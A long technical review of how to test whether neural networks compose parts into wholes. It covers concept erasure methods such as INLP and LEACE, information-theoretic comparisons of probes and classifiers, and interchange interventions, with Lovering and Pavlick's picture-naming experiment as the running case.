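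A drop in accuracy after many rounds of INLP is therefore poor evidence that a classifier used the concept. In Lovering and Pavlick's test, the drop on every attribute may be due more to INLP than to the encoders. Their balanced set of classes should reduce the problem, but it doesn't prevent the damage from removing more and more dimensions.

This criticism does not explain the result of the first round, where the accuracy was too high and not too low.

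### More precise removal

The worked example suggests removing the difference between the averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes this method, called mean projection, and compares it with INLP on the gender experiments from *Null It Out*. A single mean projection made gender about as hard for a linear classifier to detect as 35 rounds of INLP did. It also changed the rest of the space less, so randomly chosen words kept more of their nearest neighbours.

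In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues derive a formula that removes all linear information about a concept at once. The method's name stands for "least-squares concept erasure". It makes the covariance between the vectors and the concept zero, and it does so with the smallest average squared change to the vectors of any method that multiplies them by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. With two groups, the formula reduces to

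x′ = x − δ · [w·(x − μ)] / [w·δ],

where μ is the overall average, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and w is the direction of the best linear classifier. In words, LEACE uses the best classifier to measure how far a vector leans towards one group, then moves the vector along the line between the two averages until it leans towards neither.

In the two-feature example, LEACE and one round of INLP both move all the points onto the same line. INLP moves each point by the shortest path, which leaves the two layouts with different averages, but LEACE moves each point parallel to (1, 1), which makes the averages coincide. Mean projection also makes the averages coincide, but its average squared change is 4.5, compared with 3.6 for LEACE.

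*Erasing the Wrong Thing* explains that LEACE removes at most one dimension when a concept has only two values. For three layouts, the limit would be two dimensions. Redundant copies of a linear feature aren't a problem for LEACE, because the difference between the average representations for each value includes all of them.

Rerunning the causal test with LEACE would help explain the original failure. If the classifier's accuracy on layout fell to 33% while its accuracy on shape and stroke stayed high, INLP was probably the cause, and there would be good evidence for a same-layer link. If accuracy on layout stayed far above 33% on the classes used to fit the removal, the classifier would be using something other than a shift shared by all classes, most likely information about particular combinations.

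A newer variant, SPLINCE, also preserves the covariance between the vectors and the labels of the main task. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) treats SPLINCE and LEACE as special cases of one framework. In the causal test, the 18 class names can't serve as the main task's labels, because a class name determines the layout, so preserving the covariance with the names would also preserve the covariance with layout. A researcher could instead use SPLINCE to preserve the covariance with shape and stroke.

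### Controls for the removal

In amnesic probing, the researcher removes a property from a language model's vectors and measures how the model's performance changes. This is the same kind of experiment as `is_causal`. Any removal may affect the prediction simply because it takes dimensions away. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares three removal methods, using two controls for this effect.

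One control removes random directions and checks that this harms performance less than removing the property does. INLP failed this control in two of three cases because removing random directions did more harm. Mean projection and LEACE passed in all three. The other control gives the model back the true value of the removed property. Performance should recover if the removal took away nothing else. In all three cases, it recovered better after mean projection or LEACE than after INLP.

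Both controls would be easy to add to the picture test. In the second, the classifier would receive the flattened vector of a dax and the label "horizontal", and should be able to name the dax again.

Researchers can also examine a linear classifier's weights. The difference between the weights for "dax" and "slup" is the direction that separates those two names. Researchers can measure how much of that direction lies along the layout directions that work across classes, taking into account how much the vectors vary in each direction. In deeper networks, they can use the gradient in a similar way, since it measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each direction.

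Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used gradients in this way to follow 12 linguistic concepts through the training of two language models. Probes usually became steadily better at detecting the concepts. The sensitivity of the models' prediction error to the same directions often rose and then fell, and sometimes peaked more than once. So a concept can become easier to detect while the prediction error becomes less sensitive to it.

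### Removal that is too thorough

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that non-linear methods might give different results. *Shielded Representations* (2023) presents one such method, which trains a neural network as the probe and uses its gradients to move each vector towards the probe's decision boundary. Because the probe is non-linear, the method can remove information that INLP leaves behind.

This has a drawback for the causal test. If a perfect method removed every trace of layout from the vectors, no classifier could do better than chance on layout, so every system would pass, even the one made of 18 templates. In the four-class example, such a method would have to stop the third feature, the one that encodes the combination, from distinguishing horizontal ovals from vertical ones.

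Passing the test is only meaningful if the removal takes out the representation of "horizontal" that is shared across classes and leaves any separate information about combinations intact. Linear removal fitted to many classes comes closer to this than non-linear removal does. Linear removal fitted to one slice is a worse choice because it can't separate the shared representation from a symbol for one combination.

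### Vectors that match no picture

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured how thoroughly several methods changed a target concept (completeness) and how little they changed other concepts (selectivity). The tests used BERT, a language model, and sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The target concept was whether the subject was singular or plural.

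To check each method, they used validation probes trained on different sentences from the ones used to fit the method. For removal, completeness is

1 − (k/(k − 1)) × d,

where k is the number of values the concept can have, and d is the total variation distance between the probe's output and an even split. If a validation probe for layout gave probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 after a removal, d would be about 0.27 and completeness would be 0.6.

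In BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. With two possible values, a completeness of 0.33 means the probes' outputs were on average as far from even as an 83% to 17% split. RLACE, which looks for the smallest set of directions whose removal makes a linear classifier fail, scored 0.30 and 0.78. A method that used the same classifiers as INLP to replace singular with plural, or the reverse, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

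These scores support the view that INLP's removal is incomplete, but Canby and colleagues offer another explanation for the low completeness. No English sentence of this kind has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the validation probes' training data included no vectors with number removed. The probes may make confident predictions on such vectors even if no information about number remains.

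Lovering and Pavlick's class-naming classifier has the same problem. Every picture in their dataset has a layout, so the classifier could not have learned from a picture without one. When the layout is removed from a vector, the classifier's answer may partly reflect how it handles unfamiliar vectors. Replacing "horizontal" with "vertical" avoids this, because vertical clean ovals exist.

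## Comparing parts and whole layer by layer

After their causal test failed, Lovering and Pavlick checked whether earlier layers represent the parts and the network combines them into a separate symbol for "dax" by the last layer.

This hypothesis predicts that the parts become readable in earlier layers than the classes do. It also predicts that, at any given layer, mistakes about classes come from mistakes about parts, so a layer that can't yet separate ovals from rectangles shouldn't separate daxes from blicks either. Lovering and Pavlick tested the second prediction first with overall accuracy and then picture by picture.

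### Accuracy at each layer

At every layer, the researchers trained separate probes for shape, layout and stroke, and a new classifier to predict one of the 18 classes directly. They combined the three probes' predictions into a class name, so that "oval", "horizontal" and "clean" gave "dax", and compared the accuracy of the combined probes with that of the direct classifier.

Suppose that at some layer the shape probe classifies 90% of pictures correctly, the layout probe 80% and the stroke probe 95%. The combined name is right only when all three probes are. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is the product of their accuracies, 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684, so the expected error on the class is 1 − 0.684, or 31.6%. Lovering and Pavlick write that the error on the class should equal "the product of the errors" on the parts, but that would be 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001,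 or only 0.1%.

Multiplying the probes' accuracies is valid only if their errors are independent. With the same three accuracies, all three probes could be right on as few as 65% of the pictures, if no two probes got the same picture wrong, or as many as 80%, if the layout probe got every picture wrong that either of the others did. Independence is doubtful here because Lovering and Pavlick found that early layers confuse fuzzy ovals with polygons, as people do, so errors about shape depend on the stroke. Combining the probes' answers on each picture avoids the need to assume independence.

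The results matched the hypothesis. The classes became readable only after their parts did. In most of the networks, the direct classifier was about as accurate as the combined probes, and it was often slightly better, especially in the two networks without pretraining.

However, a system with no parts at all could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a template system names 70% of the pictures correctly, its wrong answers each differ from the truth in exactly one attribute, and the errors are spread equally across shape, layout and stroke. Each attribute is then wrong in a third of the 30% of cases where the name is wrong, so reading the attributes off the class names gives 90% accuracy for each. The parts seem to be recognized more accurately than the whole, and the product of their accuracies, 73%, is close to the system's 70%.

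The first prediction could still have failed. In the earlier example of four classes at the corners of a square, a linear classifier could identify every class, but a linear probe for layout learned nothing. If the networks' early layers had used a code like that, the classes would have become readable before the parts. Lovering and Pavlick's result is evidence against such a code, but not against templates in general.

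The direct classifier's slight advantage is also unsurprising. If it is linear, like the other classifiers in the study, it can reproduce the combined probes exactly by giving each class the sum of the scores for its three parts. It can also use features specific to one combination, which help the part probes less. Those features should be most common in the networks that learned the 18 classes from scratch, where the advantage was clearest.

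### Agreement on individual pictures

Two equally accurate classifiers can make different mistakes. If the class depends on the parts, then when the shape probe misclassifies a dax's ovals as rectangles, the direct classifier should also label the picture "blick". Lovering and Pavlick tested for this by measuring the normalised mutual information (NMI) between the direct classifier's answers, A, and the combined probes' answers, B.

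Mutual information is the average number of bits that one answer reveals about the other:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where the sum covers every pair of answers. It is zero if the answers are independent. NMI divides it by an average of the two entropies, which measure how varied each set of answers is:

NMI = 2 · I(A; B) / (H(A) + H(B)).

This is the default version in scikit-learn's widely used function *normalized_mutual_info_score*. The score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that each answer determines the other. Renaming the classes doesn't change the score, so a direct classifier that answered "blick" whenever the probes gave "dax", and "dax" whenever they gave "blick", could still score 1.

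Lovering and Pavlick call their measure "normalized pointwise mutual information", but they probably computed ordinary NMI. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm in the formula above for a single pair of answers, before averaging, and its normalised form usually runs from −1 to 1. They instead give a range of 0 to 1 and report how the two sets of answers as a whole relate at each layer. They don't give a formula to confirm which measure they used.

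If the direct classifier's answer were a function of the parts, NMI should have been close to 1 at every layer, even where the classifier and the probes were often wrong. In most of the networks, NMI was low until the final layer, though the CLIP vision transformer may be an exception. Lovering and Pavlick conclude that the direct classifier and the probes have similar error rates but make different mistakes, and they call the result inconclusive.

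### Why NMI is the wrong measure

The NMI between two classifiers depends heavily on their accuracy. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each classifier is right 75% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the pictures. Their NMI is then 1 − h(0.625) ≈ 0.05, where h is the entropy of a two-way outcome with that probability. If each is right 98% of the time, still with independent errors, they agree on 96.1% of the pictures and their NMI is about 0.76. In both cases, the NMI is above zero only because both classifiers predict the true label better than chance.

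A better measure is mutual information conditional on the true label, I(A; B | Y). The researcher computes the mutual information separately for the pictures of each class and then averages it. Among the daxes, the fact that both classifiers usually answer "dax" no longer counts as a connection, and only shared mistakes do. The table gives both measures for several pairs of classifiers, again with two classes:

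| How the two classifiers are related | Accuracy of each | NMI | Information given the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 75% | 0.05 | 0 bits |
| Independent errors | 98% | 0.76 | 0 bits |
| One copies half of the other's answers | 75% | 0.30 | 0.16 bits |
| Identical answers | 75% | 1 | 0.81 bits |
| Identical answers | 98% | 1 | 0.14 bits |

NMI is much higher for the unconnected pair with 98% accuracy than for the pair in which one classifier copies half of the other's answers. Conditional information is correctly higher for the copying pair. The maximum possible conditional information shrinks as errors become rare, from 0.81 bits at 75% accuracy to 0.14 bits at 98%, so researchers should report this maximum alongside the measured value.

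The same problem affects Lovering and Pavlick's 18 classes. Two classifiers that are each 98% accurate, with independent errors spread evenly over the other 17 classes, have an NMI of about 0.90. The systems named about 98% of the pictures in the grounding test correctly from the final layer, so we should expect a high NMI at that layer even without a link. In the earlier example with 68.4% accuracy, a direct classifier that made the same kinds of errors as the combined probes, but independently of them, would have an NMI of about 0.38. The NMI may therefore have risen at the final layer only because accuracy rose.

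Lovering and Pavlick also point out that NMI can be low even when there is a real link. If a layer doesn't distinguish ovals from rectangles, both the shape probe and the direct classifier may have to guess. Their guesses will often differ, although both depend on the same inadequate representation. Conditional information doesn't solve this, because independent guesses share no mistakes beyond chance.

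NMI also isn't adjusted for chance, according to scikit-learn's documentation, so random guesses among 18 names on 1,800 pictures would score about 0.03 rather than zero. This effect is small and would raise the low scores. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, object that the normalisation makes the score depend on the algorithm's own output. For example, a direct classifier on an early layer might use only a few of the 18 names, which would lower the entropy of its output and so change the NMI for reasons unrelated to the parts.

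### Shared mistakes without a link

Psychologists and vision researchers have a related measure called error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed to compare image networks with people. It records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and independent errors will both be right or both be wrong with probability

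c = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two systems with 95% accuracy and independent errors would agree on a fraction c = 0.905 of cases, so high raw agreement is little evidence that they make the same errors. Error consistency, κ, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond c by the maximum possible agreement beyond c, which gives κ = (observed − c)/(1 − c).

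Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two classifiers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of answers that one copies from the other, if it answers independently the rest of the time. For the half-copying pair in the table, κ is 0.5. But κ doesn't depend on which wrong answer a classifier gave. Lovering and Pavlick's hypothesis predicts the specific wrong answer, "blick", so conditional information suits their test better.

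Both measures work best in the middle layers, where accuracy is neither very low nor very high. If one classifier is always right, κ is zero whatever the other does. Estimates of κ are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures, and wider for classifiers with very high or very low accuracy. A layerwise comparison should therefore include confidence intervals, which researchers can get by repeatedly resampling the pictures and recomputing the measure.

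Even a reliably high score wouldn't establish a link, because some pictures are harder than others. Suppose both classifiers are always right on the easy half of the pictures and guess independently on the other half. Each is then 75% accurate. Their κ is 0.33 and their mutual information given the true label is 0.07 bits, although neither affects the other.

This happens with real networks too. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, using silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three experiments, mistakes were more consistent between networks than between people. No signal passes between the networks, so their shared mistakes must come from what they have in common, such as their training data and the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly treat consistent mistakes as necessary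 but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

A useful control for the picture test would use part probes from a different network with similar accuracy. If those probes predicted the direct classifier's mistakes as well as the original network's probes did, the shared mistakes would not be evidence of a link inside the network.

The instance test also doesn't quite match the hypothesis. Lovering and Pavlick compare the probes and the classifier at the same layer, but the hypothesis puts the parts and the class symbol in different layers. An early layer may not contain a symbol for "dax" that the direct classifier could read. A more relevant test would be whether mistakes about parts in an early layer predict the system's final answer, given the true label. A weak connection would still be hard to interpret, since later layers might use information about shape that a linear probe missed in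 the early layer.

### What it means for a concept to emerge

No layer adds information about the picture, although it is natural to describe these results as "oval" emerging in one layer and "dax" in a later one. Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, and computing one thing from another can't add information about a third (the data-processing inequality). For this to hold in a network with skip connections, activations carried past a layer have to count as part of that layer's output. The pixels therefore contain at least as much information about whether the picture shows a dax as any later layer does.

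The amount of information often doesn't change between layers. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) explain in *Partial Information Decomposition Reveals the Structure of Neural Representations* that ordinary networks almost always map different inputs to different activations. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the input, and so the label, from any layer. The layers differ in how easy the information is to read.

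*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes this precise by measuring usable information. The researcher chooses a family of probes, such as all linear probes. The usable information about a property is how much the best probe in that family reduces uncertainty about it. For example, an encrypted document has as much information about its topic as the original, but almost none of it is usable without the key.

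The earlier four-class example also shows how usable information can grow. Suppose one unit holds the shape feature (1 for ovals, −1 for rectangles), another holds the layout feature (1 for horizontal, −1 for vertical), and the four classes are equally common. The task is to detect whether the two units have the same sign. A linear probe on the two units can only guess, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer has a unit that multiplies the two, a linear probe on that unit is always right, and the usable information is one bit. The ordinary mutual information is one bit in both layers.

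"Dax" is different because it is a conjunction. A linear classifier can detect "horizontal and oval" from the same two units by adding them and checking whether the sum is greater than 1. When the direct classifier succeeds at some layer, the network may have formed a symbol for "dax" there, or it may only have made the parts clear enough for the classifier to combine them. The researcher trains the classifier separately, so the network itself may not combine the parts. This is especially likely in the three pretrained encoders, which had never learned the 18 classes.

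Low accuracy is ambiguous too, partly because Lovering and Pavlick turned each layer into a single vector by averaging over its channels. They noted that they hadn't tried other approaches. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors all over the picture, and each channel holds one detector's responses at every position. Suppose one channel responds to clean edges and another to fuzzy ones. At a given position, their activations might be (1, 0) for a clean edge and (0, 1) for a fuzzy one. Both average to 0.5, which removes the difference between them. The first layer of the small four-layer network has 64 channels, so averaging replaces 64 numbers at each position with one. If the final layer's vector was the encoder's normal output, without this averaging, part of the improvement at that layer could come from the change in procedure.

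A network can retain a concept even when it becomes harder to read. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) followed the typical colour of objects, such as yellow for bananas, through models that combine vision and language. Linear probes could detect this colour even when the pictures were greyscale. Further training of the combined model sometimes made the colour harder to read from the vision part, but it became readable again later in the model, which suggests that the training had changed how it was represented.

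A probe's success on early layers can also be misleading. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether probes could identify which side of an edge belongs to an object. Probes on early layers did better than chance on natural images but fell to about chance on images designed to test generalisation, apparently because they relied on features that only tend to occur with the right answer. A layerwise test of parts should therefore repeat the reuse test at every layer.

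### Evidence from other layerwise studies

Image networks tend to represent simple properties in earlier layers than complex ones. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) studied four pretrained twelve-layer vision transformers, using an automatic method that labels a unit with the word that best fits the pictures that activate it most. Colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last, where objects, plants and animals were much more common. The number of different concepts roughly doubled from early to late layers.

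A vision transformer's architecture doesn't force this order, because the network can combine information from the whole picture in its first layer. In a convolutional network, early units respond only to small patches, which can show an edge but not the arrangement of several shapes. But Dorszewski and colleagues labelled units without changing them, so their results show the order in which concepts appear, not whether "green" helps to produce "plant". They also kept only the best-fitting labels, which covered a little over 300 of the 768 units in each layer.

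The representation of a part may be spread across several layers. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compared three models with HowNet, a database in which experts break concepts into basic units of meaning called sememes. The study used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features, to search for the features that best matched each sememe. Most sememes needed several features from different layers, and over half needed more than six. Match quality had almost no correlation with how widely the features were spread across layers.

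If that pattern holds for pictures, a probe on one layer could miss part of what represents "horizontal". The study matched features to sememes but did not test what the features do, so it is evidence only that the two vary together. Here, too, the composition runs in an unexpected direction, because several learned features together correspond to one of the experts' basic parts.

### Separating what the parts and the whole contribute

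Conditional probing could improve on the comparison between the combined probes and the direct classifier. Hewitt and colleagues designed it to measure what a layer adds to a baseline. They train one probe on the baseline and the layer together and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the layer, then subtract the second probe's performance from the first's.

The study that introduced conditional probing used the input layer of RoBERTa, a language model, as its baseline. Ordinary probing suggested that information about parts of speech faded in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the input layer had faded, and that the information the network had derived from context remained. Comparing the accuracies of the two layers would not have revealed this, because a layer can have lower accuracy than the baseline and still contain information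 that the baseline lacks.

For daxes, the baseline could predict the class from the scores of the three part probes. If adding the rest of the layer made no difference, a linear classifier could get everything useful about the class from the parts. An improvement would mean that the layer contained more, perhaps a separate symbol for "dax" or information about the parts that the probes had missed. To tell which, the researcher could check whether the improvement carried over to new combinations. Better information about "horizontal" should help with all of them, while a symbol for "dax" should help only with daxes.

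Partial information decomposition divides the information that several sources carry about a target. Information is redundant if each of two sources provides it alone, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it takes both together. In the same-sign example, neither unit alone carries any information about the target, but the pair carries one bit, so all the information is synergistic in the ordinary sense. If "dax" had its own unit and the parts were also present, much of the parts' information about the class would be redundant with that unit's.

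Ehrlich and colleagues use this decomposition to define representational complexity, which is roughly how many units you must observe at once to get an average piece of information about the label. Complexity is 1 if each label has its own unit, as in the template system. It is 1.67 for sixteen labels written as binary numbers across four units, where each unit contributes to many labels, much as parts do in a symbolic system. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, complexity fell from one hidden layer to the next and over training.

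A fall in complexity fits the idea that later layers form a separate symbol for each class. But complexity could also fall in a network that doesn't represent parts such as "oval", since the measure concerns only units and labels. The method is hard to apply to large layers. With five sources, the decomposition has 7,579 terms, and with six it has more than 7.8 million, so researchers have to sample units or group them. The results also depend on which of several definitions of redundancy they use. Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks whose activations could take only a few values to make the quantities meaningful.

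None of these measures involves changing the network, so they can't distinguish a part that causes the whole from one that only accompanies it. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) propose a causal measure called effective information in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*. They replace all the activations in one layer with independent random values and measure the mutual information between those values and the next layer. The random values share no cause with anything else in the network, so any information about them in the next layer must have come through the connections.

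Their networks had only five or six units in each hidden layer, yet each measurement took ten million random samples, and large layers would need many more. Random values also put a layer into states that perhaps no picture would produce, and they change every concept at once. Effective information therefore measures how strongly one layer affects the next, but it can't isolate the effect of "horizontal" on "dax". To isolate that effect, a researcher has to change only the layout and keep everything else as it would be for a real picture.

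## Swapping one part for another inside the network

In a swap intervention, a researcher replaces the network's internal value for one concept with the value for another and observes the output. For a dax, the researcher could change "horizontal" to "vertical" in the vector and leave shape and stroke alone. If the network uses its layout representation to name the class, it should now give the name for vertical clean ovals.

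### Why a swap can tell more than a removal

Removing layout from the vector should make the classifier worse at layout, but general damage to the vector can do the same. A swap should make the classifier give one particular wrong name out of 17, which random damage would rarely do. A swap also avoids giving the classifier a vector that matches no picture.

In the system of 18 templates, the vector for a dax has 1 in the dax place and 0 everywhere else. To swap the layout, the researcher subtracts the average vector of the six horizontal classes and adds the average vector of the six vertical ones. This leaves 5/6 in the dax place and puts 1/6 in each vertical place, so the system still outputs "dax". Making the change four times as large lowers the dax place to 1/3 and raises each vertical place to 2/3. The system then outputs a vertical class, but that class is as likely to be fuzzy polygons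 as clean ovals. A system with separate values for shape, layout and stroke would output the vertical clean ovals every time.

A swap can also show that a classifier uses a feature it could do without. In the earlier four-class example, the vector for a horizontal oval was (1, 1, 1), where the third feature is the product of shape and layout. Suppose the classifier gives the three features weights of 3, 2 and 1. Removing layout doesn't change its answer, because the third feature still separates horizontal ovals from vertical ones. Swapping layout gives (1, −1, 1), which changes the answer, because "vertical oval" now scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 and "horizontal oval" scores 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. If the weights were 3, 1 and 2, the answer would stay the same. A classifier can therefore use layout and still give the same answer after a swap, if something else outweighs layout.

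### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, take the new value from a second input, which makes the swap an interchange intervention. They explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the sum at some location, and then adds the third. The test has four steps:

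1. Run the network on the second input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at that location.
2. Run the network on the first input, (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at that location with the recorded ones, and let the rest of the network compute its answer.
3. Do the same in a symbolic model of the hypothesis. The stored sum becomes 4 + 5 = 9, and adding the 3 from the first input gives 12.
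4. Compare the two answers.

If the location held only the first number, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, so the test distinguishes the two hypotheses. If the network's answers match the symbolic model's for every pair of inputs, the location plays the role of the sum. When this holds for every variable in the symbolic model, that model is a causal abstraction of the network. This means it is a simpler causal model whose variables correspond to parts of the network, and matching interventions on the two have matching effects.

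Geiger and colleagues applied the method to pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The network had to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it (as it does here), or does neither. A symbolic algorithm finds the right answer by working out how matching phrases such as "baker" and "angry baker" relate, then combining these relations step by step. On a difficult set of new pairs, BERT was 88.5% accurate, compared with 46.3% for a BiLSTM, a simpler, recurrent network.

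For each phrase relation, the researchers tried many locations in the network and swapped values between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples. They looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap gave the same answer as the symbolic algorithm. BERT had a sizeable group for almost all the relations, while the BiLSTM's groups were much smaller.

For the relation between the two object phrases, probes succeeded at nearly every location in BERT that the researchers tried, but swaps succeeded at only a few. Geiger and colleagues also built a small network in which a probe finds information that the network doesn't use to produce its answer.

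This is good evidence that BERT's answers depended on representations of the parts, at least for some inputs. But the researchers selected each group for its consistency, so the result doesn't describe BERT's behaviour on all sentences. They also trained both networks to predict the relations between phrases and not only the final answer. Lovering and Pavlick's networks learned only from class names, which is a harder test of whether a network will use the parts without being trained to.

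### Swapping colours in vision-language models

A vision-language model turns a picture into a series of vectors, one for each patch, and passes them to a language model that can answer questions about the picture. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, swapped concepts in three open models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. They compared three ways of finding a concept vector, the direction that stands for a concept:

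- **Plain probes:** they trained a probe to detect the concept in drawings of several coloured shapes and used the direction it learned.
- **Constrained probes:** they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If the vectors for all 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes were sums of a colour and a shape, they would vary in only 5 + 5 = 10 dimensions. The researchers therefore kept the ten main directions of the probe vectors and discarded the rest.
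- **Class averages:** they averaged the vectors of patches showing the concept, taken from drawings of single shapes, and subtracted the overall average.

They scaled each concept vector to length 1. To replace concept A with concept B, they changed every patch vector h to

h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B.

To replace red with blue, the method measures the component of a patch's vector in the red direction, subtracts it, and adds a component of the same size in the blue direction. Patches with little red hardly change. This removes all of the red component only if the two directions are perpendicular. If their cosine similarity is 0.3, for example, 30% of the red component remains, because the blue vector points partly towards red.

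The first test used 60 photographs, ten for each of six colours, which gives 300 possible changes to another colour. A swap succeeded if the model's output then gave the new colour. The second test used drawings and replaced a colour–shape pair, such as "red square", with another, such as "blue triangle". It was stricter because the output had to include the new object, leave out the old one, and still include a third object in the same drawing.

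| Swap and source of the vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, plain probes | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Colour, constrained probes | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Colour, class averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Colour–shape pair, plain probes | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Colour–shape pair, constrained probes | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Colour–shape pair, class averages | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

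Class averages did best in Qwen and Gemma, but constrained probes did best in InternVL. In a preliminary experiment on the shapes of objects in photographs, even class averages succeeded in only 19.7%, 1.1% and 25.8% of swaps, respectively. Qwen's success rate depended heavily on the original shape, at 86% for stars and 1% for squares. Savietto and colleagues suggest that success rates were low because the simple shapes in their drawings are too different from the shapes of real objects.

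### What this suggests about the 2022 failure

The plain probes for colour were at least 99.6% accurate on new drawings, but swaps based on them almost never worked in Qwen or Gemma. The class averages show that both models use colour information at that point, so a researcher who had tried only plain probes could have wrongly concluded that they don't.

A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to whether its vectors will work in a swap. Savietto and colleagues tried a probe that averages all the patches before classifying. In Qwen, it detected colour–shape pairs less accurately than the plain probe (88.3%, compared with 99.9%), but swaps using its vectors succeeded 53.5% of the time, while swaps using the plain probe's vectors never succeeded.

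Lovering and Pavlick's removal method also relied on probe directions, which can leave much of a concept in place, so their encoders may have failed the causal test because of the choice of directions. Savietto and colleagues' results don't settle this, because their study tested other models, replaced concepts instead of removing them, and asked about familiar colours and shapes instead of invented classes. Probe directions don't always fail, since plain probes succeeded in most colour swaps in InternVL. The probes and the averages also came from different drawings, which may explain part of the gap in their results.

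A direct check on Lovering and Pavlick's own encoders would be to take the vector of a dax, subtract the average vector for horizontal pictures, add the average for vertical ones, and see whether the classifier then outputs the label for vertical clean ovals.

### From an early part to a later whole

The colour swaps show that changing a part can change the object described in a model's output. In one example, Qwen's output described a red rose as blue. The pair swaps are weaker evidence about parts because they replaced a whole pair with one that differed in both colour and shape.

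The evidence that the pairs are made of parts comes from comparing their vectors. Vectors for two pairs with the same colour or the same shape were more similar than vectors for pairs that shared neither, and it made little difference which colour or shape they shared. We would expect this if each vector were the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. The result doesn't show that the model first represents "red" and "square" and then uses them to produce "red square". Savietto and colleagues made all their swaps at the output of the vision encoder, and they acknowledge that they didn't study how the model computes the vectors.

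A test for a cross-layer link needs a network that learned the composites in training, such as Lovering and Pavlick's two networks without pretraining. The experiment could work as follows:

1. Run the network on a dax and record the composite's representation in a late layer.
2. Run it again on the same picture, but replace "horizontal" with "vertical" in an early layer and let the later layers do their work.
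3. Check whether the late layer now represents a vertical clean oval and whether the network gives that answer.
4. Repeat the early swap, but restore the composite's original value in the late layer and leave everything else there as it is. See whether the answer returns to "dax".

The last step tests whether the part affects the answer through the composite. The possible results differ in what they suggest:

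| Late composite after the swap | Answer after the swap | Answer after restoring the composite | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical clean oval | Vertical clean oval | Dax | The part produces the whole, and the answer depends on the whole |
| Vertical clean oval | Vertical clean oval | Vertical clean oval | The part produces the whole, but the answer depends more on something else, such as a late copy of the part |
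| Dax | Vertical clean oval | Nothing to restore | The part affects the answer without going through this composite |
| Dax | Dax | Nothing to restore | The swap was ineffective, or the network doesn't use the part in that layer |

The researcher needs to restore only what is specific to the combination, like the third feature in the four-class example. If the researcher restored the entire late vector and no connections skipped that layer, the answer would return to "dax" whatever the network was doing, because everything after the layer depends only on that vector. A milder version of this problem arises if the direction for "dax" is just the sum of the directions for "oval", "horizontal" and "clean", because restoring it would also restore "horizontal". As a control, changing the vector by the same amount in a random direction should not bring the answer back.

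Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, carried out part of this design on four vision-language models. They used matched pictures that differed only in the feature that decided the answer, such as the colour of a marked shape. They replaced all the image vectors of one picture with those of its match, at a single layer each time. In early and middle layers, this moved the answer scores towards the matched picture's answer more often than a control replacement did. The effect was less consistent in the last layer they tested, although a linear probe could still decode some of the features in late layers.

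These swaps changed answers about the swapped feature itself, so they don't show whether the feature helps to produce a composite. Xu and colleagues also asked a composite question about which side of a picture had more red circles, some of them partly hidden. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models averaged 58.6% on this question, where guessing gives 50%. They averaged 87.2% to 91.4% on the separate judgments. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble combining the judgments. But the models identified partly hidden shapes only 73% to 81% of the time, and misjudging a few shapes can make a count wrong, so some of the composite errors may come from errors about the parts.

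### Giving each part to the right object

When a picture has several objects, the network must bind each colour to the right shape as well as recognise the parts. A red square and a blue circle, for example, have the same parts as a blue square and a red circle. Lovering and Pavlick's pictures don't test this because each contains only one kind of shape.

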